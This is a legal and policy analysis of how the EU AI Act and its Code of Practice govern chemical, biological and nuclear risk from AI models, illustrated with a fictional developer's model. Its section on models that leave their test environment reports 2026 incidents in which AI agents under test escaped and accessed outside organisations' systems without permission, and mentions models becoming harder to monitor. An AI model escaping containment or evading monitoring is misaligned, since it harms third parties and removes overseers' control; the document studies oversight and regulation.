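For each of the four compulsory risks, Marelle must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that M2 has not reached. The Code sets no tiers itself, so Marelle decides how much help with a weapon is too much, but it must justify its decision.

Suppose Marelle sets its critical tier at the point where M2 doubles a beginner's odds of completing a set of harmless laboratory tasks. A trial like the one in 2025 would probably miss an effect of that size, so Marelle could easily find no significant difference and wrongly conclude that M2 was below the tier.

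The Code gives some protection against this. Marelle must leave a safety margin for weaknesses in its tests, and Samwald and colleagues mention adequate sample sizes and measuring statistical power, but only as examples of rigour. Marelle may also express its risk estimate in words such as "moderate", which an outsider would struggle to prove wrong.

If Marelle finds the risk unacceptable, it may not continue to develop, release or use M2 until it has reduced the risk and assessed the model again. It may have to restrict access to M2 or withdraw it.

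Marelle judges its own risks, so it matters a great deal who inside the company does so. Under the Code, the executives who run research and products are responsible for managing the risks their work creates. An executive with no role in that work monitors how they manage those risks. A board committee oversees the process, and someone such as the head of internal audit reports to the board on whether it works. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis with a checklist for companies, concentrates on this division of roles because it considers this the area most in need of clarification.

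#### Safeguards and security

Marelle could filter M2's answers, train the model to refuse dangerous requests or give some functions only to vetted users. The safeguards it chooses must withstand attempts to get around them and suit the way Marelle releases the model. An open release is harder to justify because anyone who downloads M2 can run it without Marelle's filters and retrain it to stop refusing.

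The Code also encourages companies to reduce biological risk without unduly weakening a model's usefulness in medicine, and acknowledges that this takes more effort than less targeted methods.

Someone who stole M2 could also run it without Marelle's filters. At a minimum, Marelle must protect the model against insiders and against outside groups with roughly the skills of ten experienced professionals, several months, up to €1 million and major existing infrastructure for cyberattacks, but no state backing. The Code covers foreign intelligence services only as "other expected threat actors", so Marelle has to decide whether it expects one. That is a large question to leave to a company when the model could help with weapons, because the company probably knows less than its government about who is trying to break in.

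The security duties do not apply if M2 is less capable than some model that anyone can already download. This makes some sense, since a thief would gain little from stealing it. However, the Code seems to compare capabilities in general, and M2 could be better at biology than a downloadable model that is more capable overall.

#### The report to the AI Office

Marelle sends the AI Office a report on M2 by the day of release. The report covers the test results, the safeguards and the reasons for releasing the model. It must also compare M2's risks with and without safeguards, so that the AI Office can see how much the model's safety depends on the filters.

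The AI Office does not have to approve the report before M2 is released. If it believes that Marelle is acting in good faith, it may accept the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it gets a shorter one immediately. The shorter report must explain why Marelle considers the risk acceptable but need not include the detailed test results, so M2 could be on sale for three weeks before any official sees them.

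After release, Marelle must update the report at least every six months while M2 is among its most capable models, with a few exceptions. It must also give independent evaluators free access to M2, including a version with few safeguards. It may not retaliate against them for publishing their findings if they follow certain rules. The public gets only a summary, and only where publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

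#### Incidents

Suppose a man fatally poisons someone and police find on his phone a long conversation with M2 about the poison. Marelle has ten days to send a first report from when it learns, or has good reason to suspect, that M2 was involved. The limit is two days if an incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model, and 15 for serious harm to someone's health. A CBRN attack has no deadline of its own, so if nobody had died yet, Marelle would have up to 15 days.

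The reports go to the AI Office and, where applicable, to the national authorities responsible for the AI Act. Samwald and colleagues expect companies to read police reports for signs of incidents, but do not ask companies to send anything to the police. Shops that sell explosives precursors, however, must report suspicious purchases even if nobody has been harmed.

The Code requires less of developers when an attempt is blocked. If Marelle's filters stop a user who seems to want a biological weapon, no serious incident has occurred and the reporting deadlines do not apply. Marelle has to update its report on M2 only if the attempt materially undermines its case that the risk is acceptable. Authorities might therefore not learn of the first sign of a plot unless Marelle reports it voluntarily or another law requires it to.

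*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

### What companies may withhold for national security

The AI Office normally receives an unredacted report on a model, except where "national security laws to which Signatories are subject" require redactions. This exception is not limited to the laws of EU member states, so it also covers American secrecy law, which binds several of the most important signatories.

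Governments test models for this kind of risk. SecureBio (2026) announced, for example, that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had commissioned biological threat evaluations from it. Suppose Marelle were American and a US agency tested M2 against classified information about nuclear weapons. If the agency classified the results and Marelle held a copy, Marelle would have to remove them from its report to the AI Office. The Office might then not see the most informative test of M2's nuclear knowledge.

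Marelle would still have to take account of the information it has gathered when deciding whether M2's risk is acceptable, so it could not ignore a classified finding that M2 was dangerous. A reassuring classified result is more of a problem, because Marelle could rely on it even though the AI Office could not check it.

The exception is fairly narrow because it applies only where a law requires the redaction, not where Marelle or a government would prefer secrecy. The framework must go to the AI Office unredacted and must describe whether and how governments influence decisions to release a model. The AI Office could thus learn that a government had a say without learning what that government had found. Reports on serious incidents may be redacted only where other EU law requires it, which could put an American company in a difficult position if an incident involved classified work.

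Ordinary confidentiality agreements could also let Marelle withhold some material. It must attach outside evaluators' reports only as far as its existing confidentiality obligations allow. If a foreign government institute tested M2 under such an agreement, Marelle might be able to leave out the institute's report. It would still have to provide the results that matter for understanding the risk, unless a national security law forbade it.

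The exception is consistent with Article 346 TFEU for secrets that belong to a member state. It also partly answers what happens when a company holds a copy of a government's classified results. The Code goes further than the treaties require by protecting American secrets, since Article 346 protects only member states. This is probably because few American companies would sign a code that might force them to break their own country's law. The Code does not settle whether a company could refuse a formal request from the AI Office on the same grounds.

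Samwald and colleagues also mention "proxy evaluations for classified materials" as an acceptable kind of test. They do not define the term, but it presumably means testing a model on unclassified tasks that stand in for secret ones. This would be particularly useful for nuclear weapons, because much of the important knowledge is secret and a private company could not lawfully write a realistic exam. The AI Office could see the results of such a test, but someone with access to the secrets would have to confirm that the tasks were good substitutes.

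### Who signed, and what the others must show

Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August 2025 that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code. By April 2026 the European Commission's official page, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, listed 28 signatories of the whole Code. In September the Commission listed 21, as eight mostly little-known signatories were no longer listed and one had been added. The list still included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The Safety and Security chapter matters to only a few signatories, because most do not make models with systemic risk.

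Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which includes the CBRN provisions (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025). Meta refused to sign any of the Code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainty and included measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025). The September list of signatories also did not include the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek, or Reflection, the American company behind the novice trial of Beam.

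Kaplan has a point about the level of detail, since Article 55 does not mention chief risk officers or a public call for evaluators. But a company that considers these measures excessive can meet its duties in another way, and the Act allows the Commission to assess whether that alternative is adequate.

Companies that do not sign the Code of Practice have the same four duties under Article 55, and must show that they meet them through what the Commission calls "alternative adequate means". artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) also says that providers may use other appropriate methods. If Meta released a model with systemic risk, it could use its own framework, tests and reporting format, but it would have to persuade the AI Office that these were good enough. The AI Office would probably compare them with the Code, since it has no other detailed standard.

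Signing makes this easier but does not guarantee compliance. Samwald and colleagues write that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" that a provider has met its legal duties. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that the Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, and that they are expected to face less scrutiny and smaller fines. He also reports that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

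Signatories also belong to a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that works on applying the Code consistently. Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that, just before enforcement began in August 2026, OpenAI publicly explained how its safety work fits the Code.

### Weaknesses in how companies assess biological risk

The most detailed criticism of how the system handles biological risk comes from GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, argues that the rules leave companies considerable discretion over how they evaluate biological risks, document them and report them to the AI Office. It finds three weaknesses:

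- Companies use different methods, baselines and reporting formats, so it is hard to compare their results.
- They mostly test the standard public version of a model and pay less consistent attention to other versions, such as those they offer to vetted users.
- Outsiders can see little of how companies monitor, escalate and respond to signs of biological risk, before or after release.

The Code's flexibility makes different companies' results hard to compare. One company could measure uplift against a search engine and another against a rival chatbot, as Reflection did with Kimi K3. Both approaches could be acceptable under the Code, but the results would measure different things.

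GovAI makes nine recommendations, with five priorities:

| GovAI's priority | What the Code already requires |
|---|---|
| Evaluate biological risk when vetted users get special access | The risk assessment covers all versions that together create the risk, including those with few safeguards |
| Set up monitoring, escalation and incident reporting for biological risk | General monitoring and incident reporting, with nothing specific to biology |
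| Report how well safeguards perform and resist biological misuse | Tests of safeguards, including under attack, and a description of their limits |
| Tie each capability threshold to named responses | A high-level description of the safeguards for each tier |
| Report biological uplift in a standard format | Results in a format of the company's choice |

Special access matters for national security as well as for research. A company might give vaccine developers or a ministry's biodefence unit a version of a model without the usual biological filters. The AI Act does not settle whether the company's risk assessment must cover that version, but Samwald and colleagues' definition of a "model" suggests that a signatory's assessment must. GovAI criticises companies for not examining such versions consistently.

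According to GovAI, some of its recommendations depend on the AI Office issuing guidance or revising the Code. The clearest example is a standard format for uplift, since no company can impose one on its competitors. Companies could act on most of the other priorities now. Nothing in the Code stops Marelle from naming the exact safeguards it will add at each tier, or from setting up a team to handle suspicious biological requests. The AI Office could still help by saying it expects these steps. It has already asked companies about outside evaluation and post-release monitoring in its first formal information requests, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

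GovAI is well informed, but it has some stake in the matter. It belongs to the consortium that the AI Office has hired to help monitor CBRN risk, and standard reporting would make that work easier. Even so, the Code's text supports much of GovAI's criticism. Companies might fairly object that a rigid format would soon be out of date, because test methods change quickly.

The lack of scientific agreement is also an obstacle to standard rules. In June 2026, GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* concluded that there was no agreed way to judge whether safeguards against biological misuse work, or how much stronger they should become as models improve. Any format that the AI Office prescribed would have to rely on methods that experts still dispute.

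### What public tests can and cannot show

Companies often publish benchmark scores when they release a model. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) examines how much these scores reveal about the risks in the Code.

They chose five benchmarks from those that five large developers reported, plus a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam. Together the six contain 194,955 questions. An AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the questions by which of the capabilities and tendencies listed in the Code they test. To check its work, human experts sorted 597 of the questions. The model agreed with them well, scoring 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

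Only 17 of the 194,955 questions tested CBRN capabilities. Prandi and colleagues also estimated the share of questions that covered each of the four compulsory risks as a whole, which was 88.2% for harmful manipulation, 1.7% for CBRN risk, 0.8% for cyber offence and 0.4% for loss of control. The 1.7% overstates the coverage of CBRN risk, because all but 17 of those 3,396 questions concern more general matters, such as whether a model tends to help with illegal acts. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight.

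The study shows convincingly that high scores on general benchmarks are almost no guide to weapons risk. It is much weaker evidence that companies neglect this risk. Prandi and colleagues' own survey found that OpenAI and Anthropic used tests from SecureBio, but the researchers did not include these among the six. They also acknowledge that companies commission confidential outside evaluations, but reply that the public cannot hold companies to account for tests it cannot see. That is a good argument for publishing more, though detailed results on biological weapons could themselves be dangerous. The researchers also had to decide which questions belonged to which risk, because the Code does not specify this.

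*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) describes the Systemic Risk Index, a public dashboard that grades 18 models on the Code's four compulsory risks, using 1,188 items from 19 existing safety benchmarks.

A model may have seen a public benchmark in training and learned to refuse the exact requests it contains. Emmerson and colleagues therefore reworded the requests, made them more or less formal, framed them differently or asked the model to reconsider its answer. They also placed each request in a simulated workplace, with invented documents and a conversation history. Only the altered versions count towards a model's score, and a higher score means safer responses.

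The dashboard shows either a model's average result over all versions of a request or its worst result for each request. Switching to the worst result lowered the models' overall scores by 14 to 37 points. This is the most useful finding for CBRN risk because an attacker can keep rephrasing a question until one version works.

The overview, which appears to use the worst-case setting, gives these CBRN scores out of 100:

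| Provider | CBRN score | On the Commission's list, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 85.7 | Yes |
| OpenAI | 82.4 | Yes |
| xAI | 65.4 | Safety and Security chapter only |
| Z.ai | 62.8 | No |
| Google | 60.9 | Yes |
| Alibaba | 53.6 | No |
| Meta | 37.5 | No |
| DeepSeek | 29.2 | No |
| Mistral | 9.4 | Yes |

Mistral signed the whole Code and has by far the lowest score, while Meta refused to sign and scores four times as high. Signing therefore seems a poor guide to how a company's models behave on these tests. But the scores do not show that Mistral is breaking the rules, because the tests mainly measure how readily a model answers harmful requests. A model that readily answers them but has little biological knowledge may give an attacker no real help.

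Users can adjust for this with a slider that sets how much a model's general capability counts. The formula is s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w, where s is the safety score, c is a measure of capability and w is the weight that the user chooses. With w at 0.5, a model with a safety score of 80 and a capability of 50 gets about 63, while one with a safety score of 60 and a capability of 20 gets about 69, so the less cautious model ranks higher because it is less capable. However, the capability measure covers general ability and gives little information about biology in particular.

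The checks on the CBRN results also used small samples. A person compared 24 altered CBRN requests with the originals and found that 19 still tested the same harm. Among the workplace scenarios, only five of eight did. Two AI models graded many of the answers and agreed closely with each other, but the researchers compared them with human graders on only 15 CBRN answers. Provider scores also depend on which models the researchers tested. Anthropic's score is based on Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, neither of which is in its largest class.

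Emmerson and colleagues present the dashboard as a summary of evidence and do not claim that it measures legal compliance. Readers may miss the distinction. Of 21 people who tried the dashboard, 20 said they understood what the scores meant, but only 10 said they understood what the scores did not represent.

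## Placing on the market: when the Commission can act, and with what means

The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models begin when a company places a model on the EU market. Article 3(9) defines this as making the model available there for the first time. Under Article 3(10), making a model available means supplying it for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity". This applies whether or not customers pay and wherever the company has its headquarters. An American developer that opens a free chatbot to people in Lisbon has placed the model behind it on the EU market.

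Most product law likewise starts to apply when a product is placed on the market, for practical reasons. A badly made toy endangers few people while it is still in the workshop, and once it goes on sale the authorities can hold the seller responsible. This starting point also suits Article 114 TFEU, because it is hard to argue that common rules on a model remove an obstacle to trade if nobody supplies that model in another country.

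A weapons risk can arise before a model is placed on the market, because the model contains what it learned about pathogens as soon as its training ends. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its public release. During such a period, an employee could misuse a model or a thief could copy it. Euratom inspectors, by contrast, check civil nuclear material whether or not its owner intends to sell it.

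The gap is smaller for models that do reach the market. Signatories of the Code of Practice are to manage risk over a model's whole life, including development before release. Under Recital 97 of the Act, however, the duties on models should apply once a company has placed the model on the market. The two are consistent if the AI Office can review a developer's earlier conduct once the model is released. After M2 went on sale, the AI Office could ask Marelle, the fictional developer of the last section, how it had guarded the model during training.

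If Marelle found M2 too dangerous to sell and kept it on its own servers, the model would not be released and might not be reviewed. The Act would then be weakest for the kind of model that most worries biosecurity specialists.

### Models used only inside the company

The Act does not mention "internal deployment", AI researchers' term for a developer using a model in its own business without releasing it. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their most advanced models. In a preprint for a legal commentary, Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, examines whether the EU Act also covers internal deployment.

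The AI Act's text seems not to cover models that a company uses only internally. Article 2(1)(a) covers AI systems that a company places on the market or "puts into service", which includes supplying a system for the company's own use. For models, it mentions only placing on the market. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

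Pistillo offers two ways around this. One is to read "placing on the market" broadly enough to include use in the provider's own business. A 2023 EU regulation on other products defines "in the course of a commercial activity" in roughly that way. Pistillo concedes that this reading strains the natural meaning of the words and removes most of the difference between placing a product on the market and putting it into service.

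The other is more persuasive. Companies rarely use a model on its own. They build it into a system, such as a coding agent with access to files and tools, and then put the system into service. Recital 97 treats a provider's own model as placed on the market once the provider has done this. It makes an exception for a model that serves only the company's internal work, as long as that work is not essential to anything the company supplies to others and does not affect people's rights. The Commission's guidelines also list using a model for internal processes as an example of placing it on the market.

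Suppose Marelle trains a stronger model, M3, and never sells it. Much depends on what its staff in the EU do with it:

| Use of M3 | Does the Act probably apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers study and test it | No | Articles 2(8) and 3(63) leave out research and testing before release |
| Staff draft internal memos with it | No | The work is not essential to any product and affects nobody's rights |
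| It screens customers' messages for dangerous requests | Yes | The service depends on it, and it affects the customers |
| It writes code for M4, which Marelle will sell | Disputed | It may be essential to a product, but Marelle could call it research |

The dispute over the last case depends mostly on Article 2(6), which excludes models and systems developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research and development. A model a pharmaceutical company built only to study vaccines would be excluded. M3 probably would not be if it also wrote Marelle's contracts, because research would not be its sole purpose. If M3 only helped to design M4, Marelle would have a better argument, though a judge might doubt that improving a commercial product is "scientific" research.

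Pistillo concludes that internal use brings a model under the Act unless its developer built and uses it only for scientific research, and that testing before internal use falls outside the Act. This is a sensible way to reconcile the provisions, but it has two weaknesses. First, the link from system to model comes from a recital, which is not binding, while the binding article omits internal use of models. Second, a company might keep M3 away from its European staff. Pistillo acknowledges that it is unclear what supply "in the Union" means here, and a model used only by engineers in California is hard to describe as supplied in Europe.

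The main weapons risk from an internal model is theft, since the company has few employees and knows who they are. A thief in Europe could use a model from California as easily as one from Paris, so where the company's staff work is a poor guide to where the harm might occur.

### Releases to vetted users

A company may offer a powerful model only to customers it has vetted, or give some of them a version with fewer filters. The definition of placing on the market sets no minimum number of customers. If Marelle supplied an unfiltered M2 to twenty vaccine developers and one of them was in Belgium, it would have placed that version on the EU market. Vetting customers makes misuse less likely but does not remove the company's duties.

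If all twenty customers were American, Marelle would not have supplied the unfiltered version in the EU, and those sales alone would not bring it under Marelle's CBRN duties. The duties might still cover it as a version of a model that Marelle sells in Europe.

If Marelle lends an unreleased model to a government institute or a biosecurity group that only looks for dangerous abilities, this is most naturally seen as testing before release, which Article 2(8) excludes. Treating it as supply would give companies a reason not to invite testers. But a "preview" in which selected firms use the model for their own work is supply. The Court of Justice has not ruled on where testing ends and supply begins, but what the recipient does with the model seems a better guide than what the company calls the arrangement.

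### Models that leave their test environment

The first real dispute over the Act's reach concerns models that nobody meant to release. In 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic got into the computer systems of outside organisations without permission. On 9 October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from both companies. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office considered them insufficient. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported this.

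Lawyers objected that the Act does not apply to models still in testing. According to Punto Informatico, a Commission official replied that the Commission would not apply the rules during the test phase, but that the Act applies if a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market. The official gave the attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, as an example.

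The lawyers' reading fits the wording of the Act better. Under Article 3(10), a company must supply a model for it to count as on the market. A car maker whose prototype rolls out of the factory and hits a van has caused damage, but it has not put the car on the market. Likewise, a developer whose agent attacks a website from the developer's own servers has not supplied the model to anyone. The official's test, an effect on the EU market, resembles the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65), which does not determine when the duties begin.

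Under the last sentence of Article 2(8), the exclusion for testing does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. The Commission could rely on that sentence, but neither company intended its agents to attack anyone. Even if the exclusion did not apply, the Commission would still have to show that the company had placed the model on the market.

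It has better arguments than the official's:

- If the model was already on sale when it escaped, its provider had all the usual duties, including reporting serious incidents. A new test of a released model does not take it off the market.
- If the company releases the model later, the AI Office can examine how it managed risk during development.
- Both companies signed the Code of Practice, and a signatory that disregarded it before release would find it harder to rely on it afterwards.

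The AI Office is questioning leading developers while the dispute continues. Constantin reports that it has asked, among other things, whether their models run in environments they cannot break out of. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has challenged the questions in court, and both report incidents to the AI Office, as Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for the Act, confirmed to ECO (*Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). A fine would give a company much more reason to go to court.

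The incidents were cyberattacks, but the same question could arise with CBRN risk. Suppose Marelle tests a version of M2 with its biology filters off, and a copy ends up on a public server where people in Europe download it. If the lawyers are right, Marelle has supplied nothing and the Act's duties do not apply to that model. If the official is right, they apply from the moment of the leak. The AI Office could then order Marelle to reduce the risk, but strangers would already have copies. The Act would have obliged Marelle to prevent the leak only if its duties covered testing from the start, a reading the official expressly declined to adopt.

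### The Commission's powers

The Commission's powers run from asking questions to taking a model off the market.

| Power | Article | What the Commission can do | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information request | 91 | Demand documents and other information | August and November 2026 |
| Evaluation | 92 | Test the model, itself or through independent experts | None |
| Corrective measures | 93 | Require the provider to comply or to reduce a risk | None |
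| Market restriction | 93 | Restrict, withdraw or recall the model | None |
| Fine | 101 | Impose up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

The Commission may evaluate a model if the information it has received is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. It can require a provider to reduce a risk once an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. Before requiring any measure, it may hold talks with the provider, and it can make the provider's commitments binding. It can fine a provider for breaking its duties without first evaluating the model. It cannot yet use any of these powers against models that were on the market before August 2025.

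The kind of access an evaluator gets matters for CBRN risk, because a test through the filtered public service could miss much of what someone who stole the model would obtain. The Commission's draft regulation on procedure covers access through programming interfaces and access to source code and weights (the numbers that training produces, in effect the model itself), according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

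The AI Office's power to enter company premises seems to apply to AI systems rather than models. Since the Digital Omnibus, the office also supervises systems whose provider made the underlying model, and systems built into the largest platforms and search engines. Mondaq describes inspections and interviews for those systems under a new Article 75a, but mentions only information requests and evaluations for models. An inspector might therefore enter Marelle's offices because of its chatbot, even though the CBRN duties apply to the underlying model.

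A company that refuses a request for information or access can be fined up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, as Mondaq reports. Article 101 sets the same maximum for such a refusal as for breaches of the duties themselves. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* wrongly puts the maximum at 1% of turnover or €7.5 million. Those figures match Article 99(5), which concerns misleading information given to national authorities and testing bodies.

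The Commission can impose a fine only if the breach was intentional or negligent. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million, because 3% of a larger turnover exceeds it. Lawfare calculates that 3% would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. The AI Act's 3% limit for model providers is lower than the 4% allowed under the EU's data protection law and the 6% allowed under the Digital Services Act. An order to withdraw a model from the EU could cost a company more than the fine.

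### What the Commission has asked

The first requests, in August 2026, dealt with the safety and security of models, and with copyright and the public summaries of training material.

Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the requests had gone to more than 30 companies "in two main areas", according to TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA*. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) gives the same account. Mondaq applies the figure only to the second area, reporting that more than 30 companies had failed to publish training summaries. Regnier's account is safer to rely on because he spoke for the Commission.

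Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* described an avalanche of copyright requests, while Virkkunen has said that the safety questions went to the providers of the most advanced models. Few companies make such models, so most of the 30 recipients were probably asked only about copyright, which would fit both accounts. The Commission has not named any of the recipients.

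Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, reports that the AI Office headed its letters "Simple request for information". For AI systems, companies need not answer a simple request, although they risk a fine if they answer misleadingly. Article 101 makes no such distinction for models, so a model provider that ignored the letter would take a considerable risk. Mätzler says the AI Office was very cooperative before August, and takes the requests as a sign that the Office now expects companies to have their documents ready.

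On 6 November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. According to Uuk, the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

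Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists that the Commission had received incident reports but lacked a complete picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and she suspected that companies did not always know what their agents were doing. These gaps are serious because the system depends on companies reporting on themselves. They would matter even more for CBRN risk, where the first sign of trouble might be one user's conversation among millions.

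Virkkunen told ECO on 9 November that requests for information always come first and that investigations are also possible. This suggests that the Commission had not formally opened an investigation, although several news reports describe its actions that way. That month, several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote to EU leaders to call for the Commission to follow up its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, market removal and fines. They also want the EU to be able to check what providers report, such as their computing use and test results.

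Virkkunen has said the questions concern security, outside testing, monitoring and incidents. All of these bear on weapons risk, but she has not described any specifically about biology or chemistry. Attention in late 2026 was understandably on agents that escape and attack computer systems, given what had happened.

### The people who do the work

The AI Office employs more than 140 people, Virkkunen said in reply to Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament who had asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. More than 40 of them work in the AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the unit that evaluates models has 36 people.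 The counts are from different dates and probably include different groups of staff.

About forty people have to cover CBRN risk, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation for all the leading developers. The emphasis on cybersecurity fits the events of 2026, but it means the office needs outside help with biology and chemistry.

Some of that help comes from the scientific panel, which the Commission appointed in June 2026. Its 60 independent experts serve renewable two-year terms, and no country may have more than three. According to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page, they alert the AI Office to systemic risks and advise on how to classify and evaluate models. The page lists cyber offence and the misuse of models among the panel's areas of expertise but does not mention biological or chemical weapons separately. At least two members, Cassidy Nelson and Jassi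 Pannu, specialise in biosecurity. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting on loss of control, model monitoring and self-improving AI systems.

The AI Office has also hired a consortium led by FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, and including SecureBio, to build evaluations of CBRN risk. The contract is probably the office's most direct way to get an independent view of a model's biological knowledge. Designing such tests requires people who know which steps of a dangerous procedure are difficult, and few civil servants do. The contract doesn't provide access to non-public versions of models, so the office still needs its legal powers or a company's consent to test them.

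The field is small, and roles overlap. OpenAI, Anthropic and the US government also work with SecureBio. If the AI Office uses similar tests, its results will be easier to compare with the companies' own, but any gap in SecureBio's methods could affect both. Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, sits on the scientific panel, as do Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald, who helped write the safety chapter of the Code. The Commission publishes the panel members' declarations of interest. A stricter rule against overlapping roles might leave it with few experts.

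The AI Office has opened other ways to learn about problems, including, according to Mätzler, a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build products on someone else's model. A business that uses M2 in its own software can file a formal complaint that Marelle has broken its duties. Whistleblowers may be the more valuable source for weapons risk, because employees can see models and test results that customers cannot.

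### Access by law and by agreement

Virkkunen told Müller that from August 2026 access to models would become mandatory where necessary. Before then the EU could only ask for access, as the case of Claude Mythos, a family of Anthropic models with strong cyberattack abilities, showed. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models by agreement with their developers, tested Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, before the end of summer, but ENISA got access to Mythos 5 only in September.

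This is a long delay for a market of some 450 million people. But it is not quite fair to compare Britain's results without a law to the EU's with one, because in April the Commission could not yet enforce the AI Act against model providers. ENISA, which is separate from the AI Office, also could not demand access itself, because Article 92 gives that power to the Commission. ENISA's access appears to have followed from Anthropic's offer, so both ENISA and the British institute got access through negotiation, and the institute negotiated earlier.

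Negotiated access can begin before release, so if a tester finds that a model gives dangerous help with a pathogen, the developer can still change the model or withhold it. But the developer can also refuse access, choose which government gets it, or limit what the testers may do and publish.

Legal access comes later but depends less on goodwill. If Marelle refused to give the AI Office access to M2, it could face a fine of up to 3% of its turnover. But until Marelle places M2 on the market, it is uncertain whether the Act applies. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that the Commission can evaluate models before release. That is doubtful for the same reasons that the escaped agents are a hard case. If the Commission demanded access to an unreleased model, Marelle could argue that the model is not yet subject to the Act.

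An evaluation after release may come too late if people can download the model, because the Commission cannot recall the copies. If the model stays on its developer's servers, a later evaluation can still be very useful, since the developer can add filters or withdraw the model for everyone at once.

The AI Office can use both routes. It can ask a company for early access to an unreleased model and offer the prospect of fewer surprises after release, when it could demand the same access anyway. Its dealings with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 roughly followed this pattern, moving from voluntary documents to formal questions. If a company does not intend to sell a model in Europe, whether this approach works will depend almost entirely on the company.

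## What remains with the member states

The AI Act gives the AI Office power over companies that supply AI models, but not over a person who tries to build a weapon or a foreign government that already has one. National authorities deal with these threats, and they run most of the laboratories, hospitals and military units that would matter in an attack. The EU supports them with money, training and common rules, but it can rarely give them orders.

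### Who does what

| Task | Who is responsible | What the EU contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence on weapons programmes | National intelligence services | Analysis of what governments choose to share |
| Classified threat information | The government that holds it | Secure channels, security rules for EU staff |
| Military biodefence | Armed forces and defence ministries | Research money, help with joint purchases |
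| Police investigation | National police and prosecutors | Common definitions of crimes, analysis by Europol |
| Laboratory controls | National health and safety authorities | Minimum safety rules |
| Export licences | National licensing authorities | The control list and common rules |
| Duties under the Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions | Each state that has joined them | Diplomacy and funding |

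The EU has no service that recruits agents or intercepts communications. It has analysts in the Single Intelligence Analysis Capacity (SIAC), which the European Commission's *ProtectEU* (2026), an agenda for countering terrorism, describes as the single point of entry for intelligence from member states. If a foreign weapons programme began to use commercial AI models, SIAC would probably learn of it only after a national service had noticed and decided to share the information. In the agenda, the Commission promises SIAC more resources and urges the Parliament and the Council to finish a law on information security within the EU's own institutions. Until they do, governments have some reason to hesitate before sharing secrets with those institutions.

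Each government decides what its army buys to prepare for biological and chemical attacks on its troops. In November 2026 Austria, Croatia, Germany, Lithuania, Slovakia and Slovenia declared they would explore buying CBRN surveillance equipment and services together through the European Defence Agency, an EU body. Any joint purchase would still need national approval, according to The Brussels Times' *Six EU nations join forces on military tech to cut CBRN risks* (2026).

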